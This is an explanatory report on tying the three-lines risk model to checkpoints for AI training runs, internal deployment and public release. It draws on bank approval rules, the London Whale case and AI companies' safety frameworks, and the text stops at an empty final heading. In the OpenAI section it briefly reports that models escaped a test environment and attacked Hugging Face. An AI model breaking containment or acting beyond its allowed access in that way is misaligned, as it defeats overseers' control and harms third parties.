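# Three-lines checkpoints on AI training runs, internal deployment and public release

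## The three lines and the three decisions

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk inside an organisation. The first line is the people who build and ship a product, and they own the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or safety, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who answer to the board and check whether everyone else does their part. The model is common in banking, and since 2022 researchers have proposed it for companies that train large AI models.

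Such a company makes three decisions that carry much of the risk: whether to start a large training run, whether to deploy a new model internally, and whether to release it to the public. A checkpoint is a decision point at which work may not continue until named people have reviewed and approved it. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but "snapshot" is a clearer name for that.) Attaching the three lines to checkpoints means settling, for each decision, who makes the case, who challenges it, who decides, and who later examines whether the review was genuine.

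### Who reports to whom

The usual reference for the three lines is *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a 2020 position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association. It starts with the governing body, in most companies the board of directors, which answers to shareholders, regulators and others with an interest in the company. The board decides how much risk the company is willing to take and delegates authority and resources to management.

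The first and second lines both belong to management. First line roles deliver products and services, and they remain responsible for managing risk even when the company hires specialists. Second line roles add expertise, monitoring and challenge. The IIA lets a company blend the two, so one team or even one person can have both kinds of duties. It also lets the head of a second line function, such as a chief risk officer, report directly to the board, as the law requires of some regulated financial firms. Even then, the IIA regards second line roles as "never fully independent from management", because their advice feeds into management's decisions.

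Internal audit is separate from management. Its head, the chief audit executive, is accountable to the board, which hires and dismisses that person, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets with the auditors without managers present. The chief audit executive may also report to a senior manager, but only for administrative purposes. Auditors need unrestricted access to people, records and data. They provide assurance, which is an independent, evidence-based opinion on whether the company's processes work, judged against stated criteria. Outside firms can provide additional assurance.

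The IIA states in a footnote that the numbers in the model imply no sequence and that all the roles operate at the same time, although people often picture the lines as three gates that a proposal passes in order. A checkpoint does have a sequence, so a company that wants a checkpoint has to design the order of signatures itself.

The IIA replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. The new version keeps the roles. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm, reports that the core structure is the same. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a risk-software vendor's commentary, finds no material difference from the 2020 version.

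### The life of a model, and what is hard to undo

Developers plan a large AI model by setting a computing budget, choosing data and guessing what the model will be able to do. In initial training, which can take weeks or months, a computer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts its training data well. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored higher. Many of these tasks involve tools, so the model may run code or browse websites during training. In internal deployment, staff or the company's own systems then use the model for practical work. Public release makes it available to outsiders, and later updates bring new versions, new tools and changed safeguards. The stages overlap, since staff can start using a snapshot of the model while reinforcement learning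 continues on a later one.

The decision to start a training run rests on less evidence than the other two, because the model does not exist yet and nobody can test it. The company cannot recover the money and computing time it spends, and an executive who has spent them has a strong reason to want a usable product. The resulting model weights are a more serious concern, because once someone steals them, the company can no longer delete every copy. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that can arise before public release.

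An administrator can switch off access to an internally deployed model in minutes, but undoing what the model has already done is harder. A coding model with access to the company's repositories may have changed thousands of lines, including some in the software that trains its successor, and nobody may notice a bad change for months. Outsiders also know little about how companies decide on internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with the growing transparency about external releases, and cites other researchers' suggestion that internal governance for such decisions may be largely absent.

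If a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot get the copies back. If it runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it can restrict or withdraw the model later, but it cannot recall what users have already made with it, and customers who have built products on the model will object. As a model moves towards release, the evidence about it improves, but the company's options for reversing course tend to shrink. This is the main argument for having earlier checkpoints as well as a review at the end.

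### What a checkpoint consists of

A company can think hard about any of these decisions without having a checkpoint. A checkpoint has seven parts:

- A trigger, fixed in advance, that makes a review compulsory: a run above a certain computing budget, the first use by staff, a public launch, or a material change to a model that has already passed.
- The evidence that the team must hand over, such as test results on a particular snapshot, and the date by which reviewers need it.
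- A reviewer who did not produce that evidence.
- A decider, who may be someone other than the reviewer and who answers for the outcome.
- The power to stop. In practice this means that something stays locked until approval arrives, for example the computing allocation or the access permissions.
- A record of who decided what, on which evidence, about which snapshot, and over whose objections.
- A consequence of refusal: what the team must fix, who can hear an appeal, and what happens to the model meanwhile.

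Leaving out one part tends to weaken the others. If the company has not defined what triggers a review, the team that wants to go ahead also decides whether one is due. If a refusal has no set consequence, the team can return a week later with the same evidence or find a more sympathetic executive.

Published policies are often incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which they set risk thresholds and the safeguards each threshold requires. One framework scored 50% for its go/no-go protocol. It included risk matrices for deployment decisions and a promise to delay deployment until the company had mitigated the risks, but it did not fully explain the basis for a decision or identify who makes it. It also scored zero for naming risk owners and zero for having a management-level risk committee.

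*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an approval sequence that comes closer to a full checkpoint, though only for internal deployment. One team tests the model and summarises the results and safeguards for a separate oversight board. The board reviews the reports, writes the rules for internal use and approves access for vetted staff. The team makes the model available only after the board has informed it of the decision. This order gives the board the power to stop deployment, because the people who want to use the model cannot access it until the board has acted.

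*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, in which developers track two kinds of measurement throughout training and after deployment. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, are proxies for the danger. Key control indicators, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks, are proxies for the strength of the safeguards. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, developers must make sure that the matching control indicator reaches its own.

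Under monitoring, work continues unless somebody notices a signal and acts on it, whereas at a checkpoint, work waits until somebody approves it. Monitoring can catch developments that no reviewer could have foreseen, such as a jump in ability halfway through a training run or a new technique that makes a released model more capable. But it does not make any particular person responsible for the decision to continue. A company can combine the two by requiring a new checkpoint whenever monitoring shows that a threshold has been crossed.

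### Joining the lines to the decisions

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), the best-known proposal for AI companies, distributes risk duties among research leads, risk and legal teams, and internal auditors. Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines model works. The paper discusses how companies should assign and coordinate these duties, but does not tie them to the start of a training run or the time just before a launch. Anyone who wants to know what each line should do at each decision therefore has to combine several sources, using the IIA for the roles, work on internal deployment for one approval sequence, and the literature on internal audit for the tests that auditors could run.

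The table below illustrates the result for an invented company training a model that writes and runs computer code. The roles follow the IIA, and several of the auditors' questions adapt control tests from Gomez and colleagues, but the table as a whole does not come from any of these sources.

| Decision | First line: research and product leads | Second line: safety, risk and compliance reviewers | Third line: internal audit |
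|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | What do we expect the model to be able to do, what could it do during the run with the tools we give it, and how would we halt the run? | Are the forecast and the stopping rules credible, and is security good enough for the weights that the run will produce? | Did every run above the size limit go to review, and did any begin before approval? |
| Put the model to work internally | Who needs it, which systems will it reach, and which tests has this snapshot passed? | What is the worst it could do with that access, and would our limits and logs catch it? | Do the access logs match the approvals, in date and in scope? |
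| Release the model publicly | What will outsiders be able to do with it, and are the safeguards ready for this form of release? | Did testers try hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, and is the residual risk, what remains after safeguards, within the company's limit? | Is the version on sale the version that reviewers tested, and did any launch go ahead over an unresolved objection? |

In an example of the middle row, the imaginary company bars every new model from its code repository until a review is complete. The research lead submits test results. A safety reviewer objects because the testers ran the model without the tools that engineers would give it. The head of research, who is the decider, refuses approval, and the permission system keeps the model out. Two weeks later new tests arrive, and the head of research approves access for forty engineers, with logging. The following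 spring an internal auditor samples ten internal deployments, compares the date of first access with the date of approval, and finds two in which access came first. The auditor reports this to the board. The finding is about the company's process, so it holds whether or not either model did any harm.

In this example the decider belongs to the first line and the safety reviewer can only object. A company might prefer to let the reviewer block the decision, but the three lines model gives limited guidance on this. The IIA assigns the second line support and challenge, and does not mention a veto. Schuett counts a legal or compliance team as second line only if it has no decision power. By that test, a safety team that can block a launch has taken on a first line duty. The IIA allows blended roles, which permits such a team, but both arrangements have drawbacks. A reviewer who can only object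 depends on the decider to listen, while one who can block shares responsibility for every approval and so has a reason to defend past approvals when somebody questions them.

### Why auditors do not sign off the launch

The IIA does not allow internal auditors to give the final approval, even though they are the most independent employees. To protect their independence, they make no management decisions and give no assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible. Mims reports that the 2026 revision still bars internal audit from taking on management responsibility or decision-making authority.

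The reason is what the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call self-review bias, a lack of critical perspective when reviewing one's own work. If an auditor signs off a release in March and the board asks in September whether the release reviews are any good, the auditor would have to judge the March decision, among other things. The standards presume that objectivity is impaired when auditors give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the chief audit executive temporarily holds such a responsibility, an independent third party must provide the assurance for that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards.

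Gomez and colleagues estimate that a major model is released roughly every 110 days. An auditor who signed each release would take on a new responsibility about three times a year, so the 12 months would never run out and the auditor could never audit the release process. The board would then have to look outside the company for an independent opinion on the decisions that worry it most.

Auditors may still be useful before a decision. The standards allow them to advise, for instance on how to design a checkpoint, provided the chief audit executive confirms that the advice does not compromise a later audit and staffs that audit accordingly. According to Protecht, the first line makes decisions, the second improves their quality, and the third gives assurance over how the company makes them.

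Some audits are hard to fit into this division. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, which examine its dangerous abilities and the reliability of its safeguards, from audits of governance, which check that the right people decided with the right information. They describe model audits as directly gating releases. If a launch has to wait for a favourable audit result, the auditor has something close to a veto, even though a manager formally decides. Governance audits avoid this problem, cost less and cause less delay, but they can pass a company whose paperwork is better than its controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 breach. Auditors of AI companies therefore need technical evidence too, and they can gather it without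 becoming approvers if they test a sample of past decisions. The models in the sample will already be in use by then, but if auditors find that a review was only a formality, managers can still change the next decision, and they can restrict a released model if the company still controls the weights.

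## From bank approval rules to the first proposals for AI companies, to 2023

The origins of the three lines model are unclear. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control, and guesses that it emerged in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and a UK financial regulator may have been the first to mention the model explicitly, in 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when supervisors started recommending it and paying more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees.

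The three lines model assigns roles but doesn't specify when people must carry them out. Bank supervisors filled part of this gap with separate rules for particular decisions. Two of these, whether to launch a new product and whether to start relying on a new model, resemble decisions AI companies face.

### How banks approve new products

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, covers new products in its guidelines on internal governance, reissued in 2021. Under these guidelines, a bank's top management body should approve a written policy on new products, new markets and significant changes to existing products. The policy defines what counts as new and lists the questions the bank must settle before it decides, such as whether the product is legal, how to price it, how it affects the bank's overall risk, and whether staff and systems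 can cope with it. Each decision to launch names the business unit and the individuals responsible.

Risk and compliance staff, who belong to the second line, take part in the approval. They assess the new activity under a range of scenarios, look for weaknesses in the bank's controls, and judge whether the bank can manage the new risks. The risk function can also require a change to an existing product to go through the full procedure. Without that power, a business unit could skip the review by calling a new product a small variation on an old one.

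Under the EBA's guidelines, risk staff have no automatic veto, but the head of risk can challenge a decision and put the objection on record. A bank can also let the head of risk veto decisions made below the management body, but it must then write down which decisions the veto covers and how a business unit can appeal. It should choose between these arrangements before a dispute arises. The guidelines let each bank decide how long the review takes. They may change, since the EBA's *Consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* (2025) ran from 7 August to 7 November of that year (CRD is the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law behind the guidelines).

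### How banks validate models

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of such models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

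Its central demand was validation, meaning checks by people with some independence from the model's builders and users. The regulators also asked for "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the competence to find faults, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. They generally expected banks to validate models before using them. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to bar the model or tightly constrain its use until the problems were fixed. If a bank lacked the data for full testing, it could still use the model, but it had to document the gap and tell users and senior management.

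This comes close to a checkpoint, and it covers what happens after a bad review, which the EBA's product rules mostly leave to each bank. It was guidance without the force of law, but bank examiners could criticise a bank for ignoring it.

US regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on it, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the replacement, covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, but says it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion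 in assets.

The replacement also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask the industry for information about banks' use of both. An AI company can still borrow the 2011 procedure but can no longer cite it as current US policy.

Another difference is that bank validators usually know what a model is for and can compare its estimates with what later happened, while a large AI model has no single purpose and its worst outcomes may be ones that nobody has yet seen. The procedural parts of the bank rules carry over more easily, especially independent review before use and a documented route for exceptions.

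### JPMorgan's new risk model, 2012

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's independent model review group approved a flawed model for estimating value at risk (VaR). VaR is the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, which for JPMorgan meant on about one trading day in twenty. Banks set limits on VaR, so when a portfolio exceeds its limit, its managers have to shrink the portfolio or get the limit raised.

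The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. Its traders in London had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One trader, Bruno Iksil, made such big bets that others in the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

That January the bank exceeded its VaR limit. According to the bank's own 2012 presentation, *CIO Task Force Update*, management temporarily raised the firmwide limit because it expected the Chief Investment Office's new model to lower the figure. The independent Model Review Group approved that model in late January, and reported VaR then fell by about half. The bank initially published an average VaR of $67 million for the office for the first quarter of 2012. In May, after returning to the earlier method, it published $129 million.

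In January 2013, a task force set up by the bank's management reported that the review had been rushed. Staff in the Chief Investment Office had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. The reviewers did only limited testing against past data and approved the model even though it ran on a series of spreadsheets that someone had to update by hand. The office was supposed to automate the process but never did. The task force also found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates when the model's author had meant to divide by their average. This error probably made the market look half as volatile as it was.

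The office kept buying and had accumulated the vast majority of its positions by 23 March, when its managers ordered traders to curtail their activity. On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Losses grew as the bank tried to reduce the position. A Senate subcommittee, which published a bipartisan staff report and held a hearing in March 2013, put the total loss at $6.2 billion or more.

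It is harder to say how much of this the model caused. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), an advocacy group's copy of a news report, describes the new formula as fuelling the loss. But traders chose the positions, and they might have lost billions even if their managers had seen an accurate VaR figure. The lower figure did keep the office within its limit for a time, which removed one occasion when someone would have had to stop and ask what the traders were doing.

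The model review had several parts of a real checkpoint, including an independent reviewer and a formal approval. But the first line set the pace, and executives had raised a limit on the assumption that the new model would lower the figure. Rejecting the model would have embarrassed both groups. The task force also found wider weaknesses in the second line. The office's risk committee met infrequently, some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and a newly appointed chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the position.

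The public learned of the change late. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, another reposted news report, quotes a letter from the bank's former finance chief, Douglas Braunstein. He argued that because the bank had reversed the change before its May filing, it did not count as a model change under disclosure law. By that reasoning, a bank could use a flawed model for months, drop it and never have to tell investors.

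JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which summarises the board's own review, lists several remedies. The board's risk committee would get more systematic reports on model approvals and breaches of significant limits, and the bank would need the committee's agreement to hire or dismiss the chief risk officer. Internal audit would add staff with risk expertise and audit the risk management function more systematically.

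The board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million, and the bank replaced the managers responsible and clawed back pay from those most directly involved. It still earned a record $21.3 billion that year. The bank could absorb the loss from a bad approval and learn from it, but it is less certain that a company could do the same after releasing dangerous model weights.

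### What Schuett proposed for AI companies

Ten years later, the AI industry had little of this structure. In the December 2022 version of his paper, Schuett reports that none of the big technology companies mentioned the three lines model in their SEC filings or other publications, although all of them seemed to have internal auditors. Medium-sized research labs, a group in which he includes OpenAI and DeepMind, did not seem to use the model either.

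He starts with the managers closest to the work, meaning the senior researcher in charge of a project at a research lab or the manager of an AI product at a big technology company. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives, because this can dilute it.

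These first-line managers have to find, estimate and reduce risks. They might search databases of past incidents, run penetration tests, or offer a model only through a controlled interface instead of releasing its weights. They also make sure the company complies with the law and its own ethical commitments, and report to the board on the overall level of risk.

For the second line, Schuett proposes the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, under a chief risk officer who is solely accountable for the risk process. They write policies and templates, train researchers, advise on particular problems, and track measures such as the number of incidents. Big technology companies already had risk teams, but these mostly focused on lawsuits and reputation. Schuett would rather widen their remit than create a separate AI risk team, because a new team could blur who is responsible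 for what. Research labs usually had no risk team and would need to build one or give the work to people in other teams.

Schuett thinks that companies should generally avoid giving second line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. But they are also the people most likely to understand what a new model could do. Schuett cites critics of the three lines model in banking, who complain that second line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the business. A lawyer or general risk manager reviewing a large AI model could easily have the same problem.

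The third line in his proposal is internal audit, which reports to the board. The auditors could check compliance, look for new risks, or examine a model and its training data or the company's governance. They could hire outside testers to attack a model before or after deployment, and should also assess whether the company has implemented the three lines properly. Big technology companies could form an AI sub-team within their internal audit team, or ask one or more of its members to focus on AI risks. Research labs usually had no auditors and would have to appoint at least one person. A company with an independent ethics board could also give some of its members third-line work.

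Schuett finished the journal version of the paper in October 2023. It adds responsible scaling policies, an early kind of safety framework, to the tools of the first line, and suggests that internal auditors look for flaws in these policies and in a company's deployment protocol. It also notes that research labs usually have no risk team, and names OpenAI's new Preparedness team as an exception.

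### Three arguments for it, and the objections

Schuett argues that the model would reduce risk in three ways.

Schuett expects the three-lines model to close gaps in coverage. When many teams deal with AI risk, two of them may each assume that the other is handling a problem, or nobody may be responsible for a diffuse risk. Writing down who does what exposes some of these gaps, and auditors can find others. A sceptic might object that such gaps are rare and concern only minor risks. Schuett thinks they plausibly contributed to a few of the incidents labelled "moderate" or "severe" in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, but he concedes that no public data show this. He answers the objection that able and willing people matter more than an organisation chart by saying that a company needs both.

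His reply is fair but incomplete. It doesn't fit JPMorgan's case well, because the bank knew exactly who was responsible for reviewing the VaR model. Those people had too little time and too little evidence. A company can assign every responsibility on its chart and still learn nothing from its reviews.

A procedure can look good on paper but fail in use, perhaps because a company tests for only one kind of danger or forgets that someone may try to get around a safeguard. Internal auditors can find such failures and report them to the board, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the three-lines model. He discusses the objection that companies are already careful when the stakes are high, but doubts that care reliably grows with the stakes, particularly in less obvious cases. He also responds to companies that claim to have something like internal audit already. As far as he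 knows, the people who do similar work there have other main responsibilities and are not independent from management.

His remaining argument is that internal auditors give the board a source of information inside the company that does not answer to its executives. Directors can dismiss a chief executive or change how the company manages risk, but they depend on executives for information, and non-executive directors work part-time. External auditors could provide some of this, but they may lack context, companies may refuse to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually describe a single moment, so Schuett wants both internal and external auditors.

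He gives more weight to the complaint, from research on other industries, that internal auditors often arrive too late and side with management. He thinks this comes from how a company sets up its audit team and whom it hires, and that AI companies should guard against it. His answer deals better with auditors siding with management than with auditors arriving late. If auditors report to the board quarterly and the company releases a model between reports, the board learns about a bad review only after the launch, however independent the auditors are.

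Schuett also collects more general criticisms. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, writing about banks in 2015, argued that the first line is rewarded for profit, that second line staff are too close to the first line, and that the model depends on the skill of individual auditors. Other critics find the model slow and expensive, or worry that each line will relax because it trusts the other two. Maria Zhivitskaya, who wrote a doctoral thesis on risk oversight in banks, adds that second line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. At an AI company, this could mean that the second line receives test results from an older snapshot, or a summary that omits the failed tests.

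Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line made up of supervisors and external auditors. Schuett mentions the view that more lines would overcomplicate the model, and notes that such alternatives are far less popular. But the proposal does point to a gap, because AI companies in 2022 lacked the outside supervision that banks have. A bank that ignored its own validators risked trouble with an examiner, whereas an AI company that had adopted the three lines voluntarily could simply drop them. Schuett leaves open whether future regulation might require the model. The draft EU AI Act did not mention it, though he thought later technical standards might.

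### How good the evidence is

Many companies say they use the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries (n=14,518), 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland (n=415), 88% reported that they had implemented it, and the share among financial institutions was 96%. These figures probably overstate adoption somewhat, because the respondents were auditors, who have a stake in the model, and the 2015 survey left out anyone unfamiliar with it. Adoption also doesn't show that the model works. JPMorgan had both a risk function and an internal audit function in 2012, when it suffered the "London Whale" trading losses.

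Schuett found no high-quality study of the three lines model itself, so the nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample is small, and managers may feel safer after an audit without being safer. Auditors may also have chosen the units with the most room for improvement.

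Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that firms that followed first and second line practices more closely performed better financially. Successful firms can afford more risk staff, so the causation could run the other way. Profit is also a poor proxy for safety at a company whose accidents may harm outsiders.

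He offers some explanations for the gap. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to different management structures, companies implement the model too differently for comparisons to mean much, and scholars may prefer to study financial results because practitioners care about those most. He thinks the model's failure to prevent past scandals is weak evidence against it and its lasting popularity is weak evidence for it, since both have other explanations. Even good results from banking might not carry over to AI companies, which focus more on research and whose products can do harm in a much wider range of ways.

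The case for the three lines model therefore rests on plausibility, as Schuett himself says. He thinks companies should ask how to implement it well instead of whether it works in general. This seems the right question for checkpoints, because the model's performance at the average company would be weak evidence of whether a safety reviewer with three days and partial test results can catch a dangerous AI model.

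### Surveys and official lists in 2023

In the spring of 2023, Schuett and several colleagues surveyed experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about what labs trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 51 respondents, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them. A separate statement calling for a risk assessment before training such models also drew support.

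So by 2023 specialists broadly accepted that the start of training deserved its own review. But each survey item was a sentence or two long, and respondents did not commit to anything by agreeing. The 98% who agreed could have included people who imagined a month of independent testing and people who imagined a short internal memo. The researchers also selected the experts they surveyed, so the figure shows agreement within a particular professional circle and is weak evidence of what product managers or investors would have accepted.

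Schuett published a separate paper on internal audit that year, describing a team that continually assesses a lab's risk management and reports to the board. He added that auditors can receive reports from whistleblowers, a benefit the three lines paper does not develop. He also admitted that such a team costs money and slows people down, and that little evidence supports it. The paper covers the company's risk practices as a whole and does not require an auditor's approval before a lab starts its next training run, so someone else would have to stop the run.

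The UK government went further towards a power to stop work on a model. In October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it published a list of emerging safety processes for companies developing the most capable models. The processes included assessing risk at several stages of a model's life, setting risk thresholds in advance, and agreeing which safeguards each threshold would require. The government said companies should be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards were not in place. It presented these as practices to consider and did not make them compulsory.

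The government's list left companies to decide whether a safety reviewer, the chief executive or the board could order a promised pause, and who could overrule them. The survey items and Schuett's papers did not settle this either, and none of these works specified how many days reviewers should have with the final version of a model. An AI company could have followed every 2023 recommendation and still announced a launch date before its reviewers received the model. Bank regulators had not set a number of days for model reviews, but they had told banks what to do with a model that failed validation, and the EBA had told banks that wanted to give a risk officer a veto to define its scope and the route of appeal.

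## Review before public release under launch deadlines, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written down who decides whether to release a model, but none of their safety frameworks sets a minimum number of days for review.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's release reviews centre on its Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from across the company. The group dates from the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, and version 2 (OpenAI, 2025) sets out its present duties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked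 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Version 2 covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A launch needs a review if the model could plausibly cross a danger threshold that no existing safeguards report covers. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model (one at or near the limit of what current AI can do) it plans to release, a new option such as letting customers retrain an existing model, and a small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the advisory group decides. Risk staff in European banks have a similar power, but the advisory group can use its power only on updates it hears about.

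Every covered model first goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, though OpenAI does not specify which staff. If the group finds the results inconclusive, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

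The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. They go to the chief executive or a designate, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore go ahead without waiting for the review. The chief executive or designate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

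The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. The committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the framework does not require executives to show the committee the two reports before the launch. If the directors learn of a disagreement a week after the launch, they can still order the company to withdraw the model, subject to the usual limits on withdrawing a released product.

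In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, with research leaders for each subject reporting to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. In both accounts, separate people now cover biology and cybersecurity. Specialists can probably judge their own field better this way, but a danger that spans fields, such as a model that hacks its way out of a biology test, might not clearly be anyone's responsibility below the head of safety.

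### Anthropic's reports and Google DeepMind's safety cases

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), the company publishes its main review document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than for each release. The report covers all of its public models and some internal ones. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis of that model. The policy does not specify how long before the launch this analysis must be ready.

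Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism only afterward.

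As an exception, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. This is a good place for a veto, because that argument can excuse almost any release and is most tempting when a rival is about to launch. The people under deadline pressure should not be the only ones judging it. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", and in practice the two officers who want the report approved will probably judge this first.

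The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions between reports, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. Requiring the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's is a stronger check than advice alone, although Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree. By Schuett's test, an officer with decision power no longer belongs to the second line. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, whose other job puts him close to the people building the models.

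Outsiders have a limited role. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. A full external review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can easily arrive after the launch. Anthropic hopes to have these reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

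The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. When a model reaches one, its developers have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is safe enough in a given setting. The company can launch the model externally only after one of its governance bodies finds the safety case adequate. The previous version, from February 2025, gave examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

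| Step | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A launch that could plausibly cross a threshold not yet dealt with | The calendar, plus any public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed | A model that reaches a critical capability level |
| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, by unspecified staff | A Risk Report by internal experts | A safety case by the developers |
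| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and usually outside experts | No adviser separate from the deciding body |
| Decision | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Power above the decider | The board can reverse the decision | Board and Trust must approve if the case rests largely on competitors' risks | None specified |
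| What the board sees | Whatever its committee asks for, at no fixed time | The report, decision and criticism, after approval | No step for Alphabet's board |

OpenAI's advisory group comes closest to a second line, because it challenges the launch team's evidence but does not make the decision. At Anthropic, colleagues challenge the draft, while the officer who might lead a second line signs the decision. Google DeepMind formally gives its reviewers the most power. A council with members from the wider company may also be less attached to a particular model than the laboratory that built it.

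In all three companies, the reviewers and the people who decide on launches belong to management. A single chain of command makes it clear who is responsible for a bad launch, but it also means that a reviewer who opposes a launch is opposing the person who controls their next appointment. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan required its board's risk committee to agree before it could hire or dismiss its chief risk officer. OpenAI and Anthropic could copy this rule without slowing any launch, but neither has written it into its framework.

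### GPT-4 in India

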